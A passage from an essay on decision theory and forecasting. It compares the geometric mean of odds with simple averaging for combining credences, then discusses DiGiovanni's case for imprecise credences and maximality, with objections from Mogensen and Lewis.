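| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |

The choice of rule hardly matters for the first pair, but it makes a sixfold difference for the second, enough to change what a funder would do.

People defend the geometric mean of odds because it gives the same result whether credences are combined before or after new evidence arrives. For example, credences of 50% and 10% combine to 25% by this method and 30% by simple averaging. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the two credences to 90% and 50%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 75%, and so does updating the combined 25%. The simple average of the new credences is 70%, but updating the combined 30% gives 79%. The geometric mean is also the natural choice for anyone who regards credences as noisy readings of the same quantity on the log-odds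 scale.

The simple average makes more sense if one of the two people is basically right and the reader can't tell which. A reader who gives each an even chance of being right should average their probabilities. The clash over new evidence then disappears, because the reader should also shift weight towards whoever thought the evidence more likely to appear. Simple averages also total 100% when the outcomes are exclusive and cover every possibility. If Ruth gives three such outcomes 50%, 25% and 25% and Omar gives them 10%, 45% and 45%, the averages are 30%, 35% and 35%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each outcome separately gives 25%, 34.3% and 34.3%, which total only about 94%.

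Very small credences strongly affect the geometric mean. If the sceptics' median had been 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the combined figure would have fallen from 1.7% to about 0.5%, while the simple average would have stayed at 10%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and five forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave that answer. People are bad at telling one tiny probability from another, so the 1.7% is much less reliable than it looks. The simple average has the opposite weakness, because it depends almost entirely on whether the worried group meant 20% or 30%.

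Neither rule gives a figure outside the range of the original estimates, although the right answer may lie outside it. Suppose Ruth and Omar both start from 1% and each reaches 10% by finding evidence that the other has not seen. Each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11, so together they should reach 55%. If they both reached 10% by reading the same book, they should stay at 10%. People who write about the far future have mostly read the same arguments, which is a reason to average their numbers instead of adding up their evidence.

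### Refusing to give one number

The choice between a 25% and a 30% probability that the galaxy will be settled may seem arbitrary, and some people think the honest response is not to choose. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that a rational person can have an *imprecise* credence, which he represents by a set of probability distributions. Someone whose set runs from 10% to 50% for settlement would suspend judgment about whether it is more probable than a coin landing heads twice in a row, less probable, or equally probable.

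Having a range of probabilities differs from being unsure of a best guess. Suppose a project would do 4 units of good if humanity settles the galaxy and 1 unit of harm if it doesn't. Its expected value is 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 20%. Someone whose best guess is 25% should support the project, however unsure they are of that figure. For someone with a range of 10% to 50%, the expected value runs from −0.5 to +1.5. DiGiovanni favours a rule called *maximality*, on which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The rule permits this person either to support the project or to leave it alone. If the project did an extra 0.1 units of good, someone at exactly 20% should support it, but the rule would still permit either choice for the person with the range.

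One objection is that the endpoints, 10% and 50%, are arbitrary too. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a point. Another objection is that a person could give every number in the range equal weight and take the middle. But the middle depends on the scale. It is 30% in probability and 25% in log-odds, the same two answers that the two averaging rules gave.

Critics also complain that maximality permits too much. Mogensen argues that under maximality, someone concerned with all the long-run effects may have no reason to prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-a-Wish Foundation, because nobody can say how population growth will affect the distant future. DiGiovanni replies that people can then decide on other grounds, such as a duty to end present atrocities, and that the mistake may be trying to add up all the consequences forever.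 This is little help to someone whose only reason for supporting a project was its effect on the far future.

Lewis gives the best reply. Forecasters who give precise probabilities on murky geopolitical questions do better than chance, so their best guesses contain information. He expects similar thinking about the effects of our actions to be better than nothing. A person who reports only "10% to 50%" hides whether they lean towards the bottom or the top. If that leaning is even slightly reliable, using it would improve their decisions.

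DiGiovanni answers that nobody has shown that such skill extends to the far future, where biases might mislead people. The evidence so far supports him, since people's accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. Lewis's reply is therefore a good argument for giving a precise number on what AI will do by 2030, but a much weaker one for doing so on the settlement of the galaxy.
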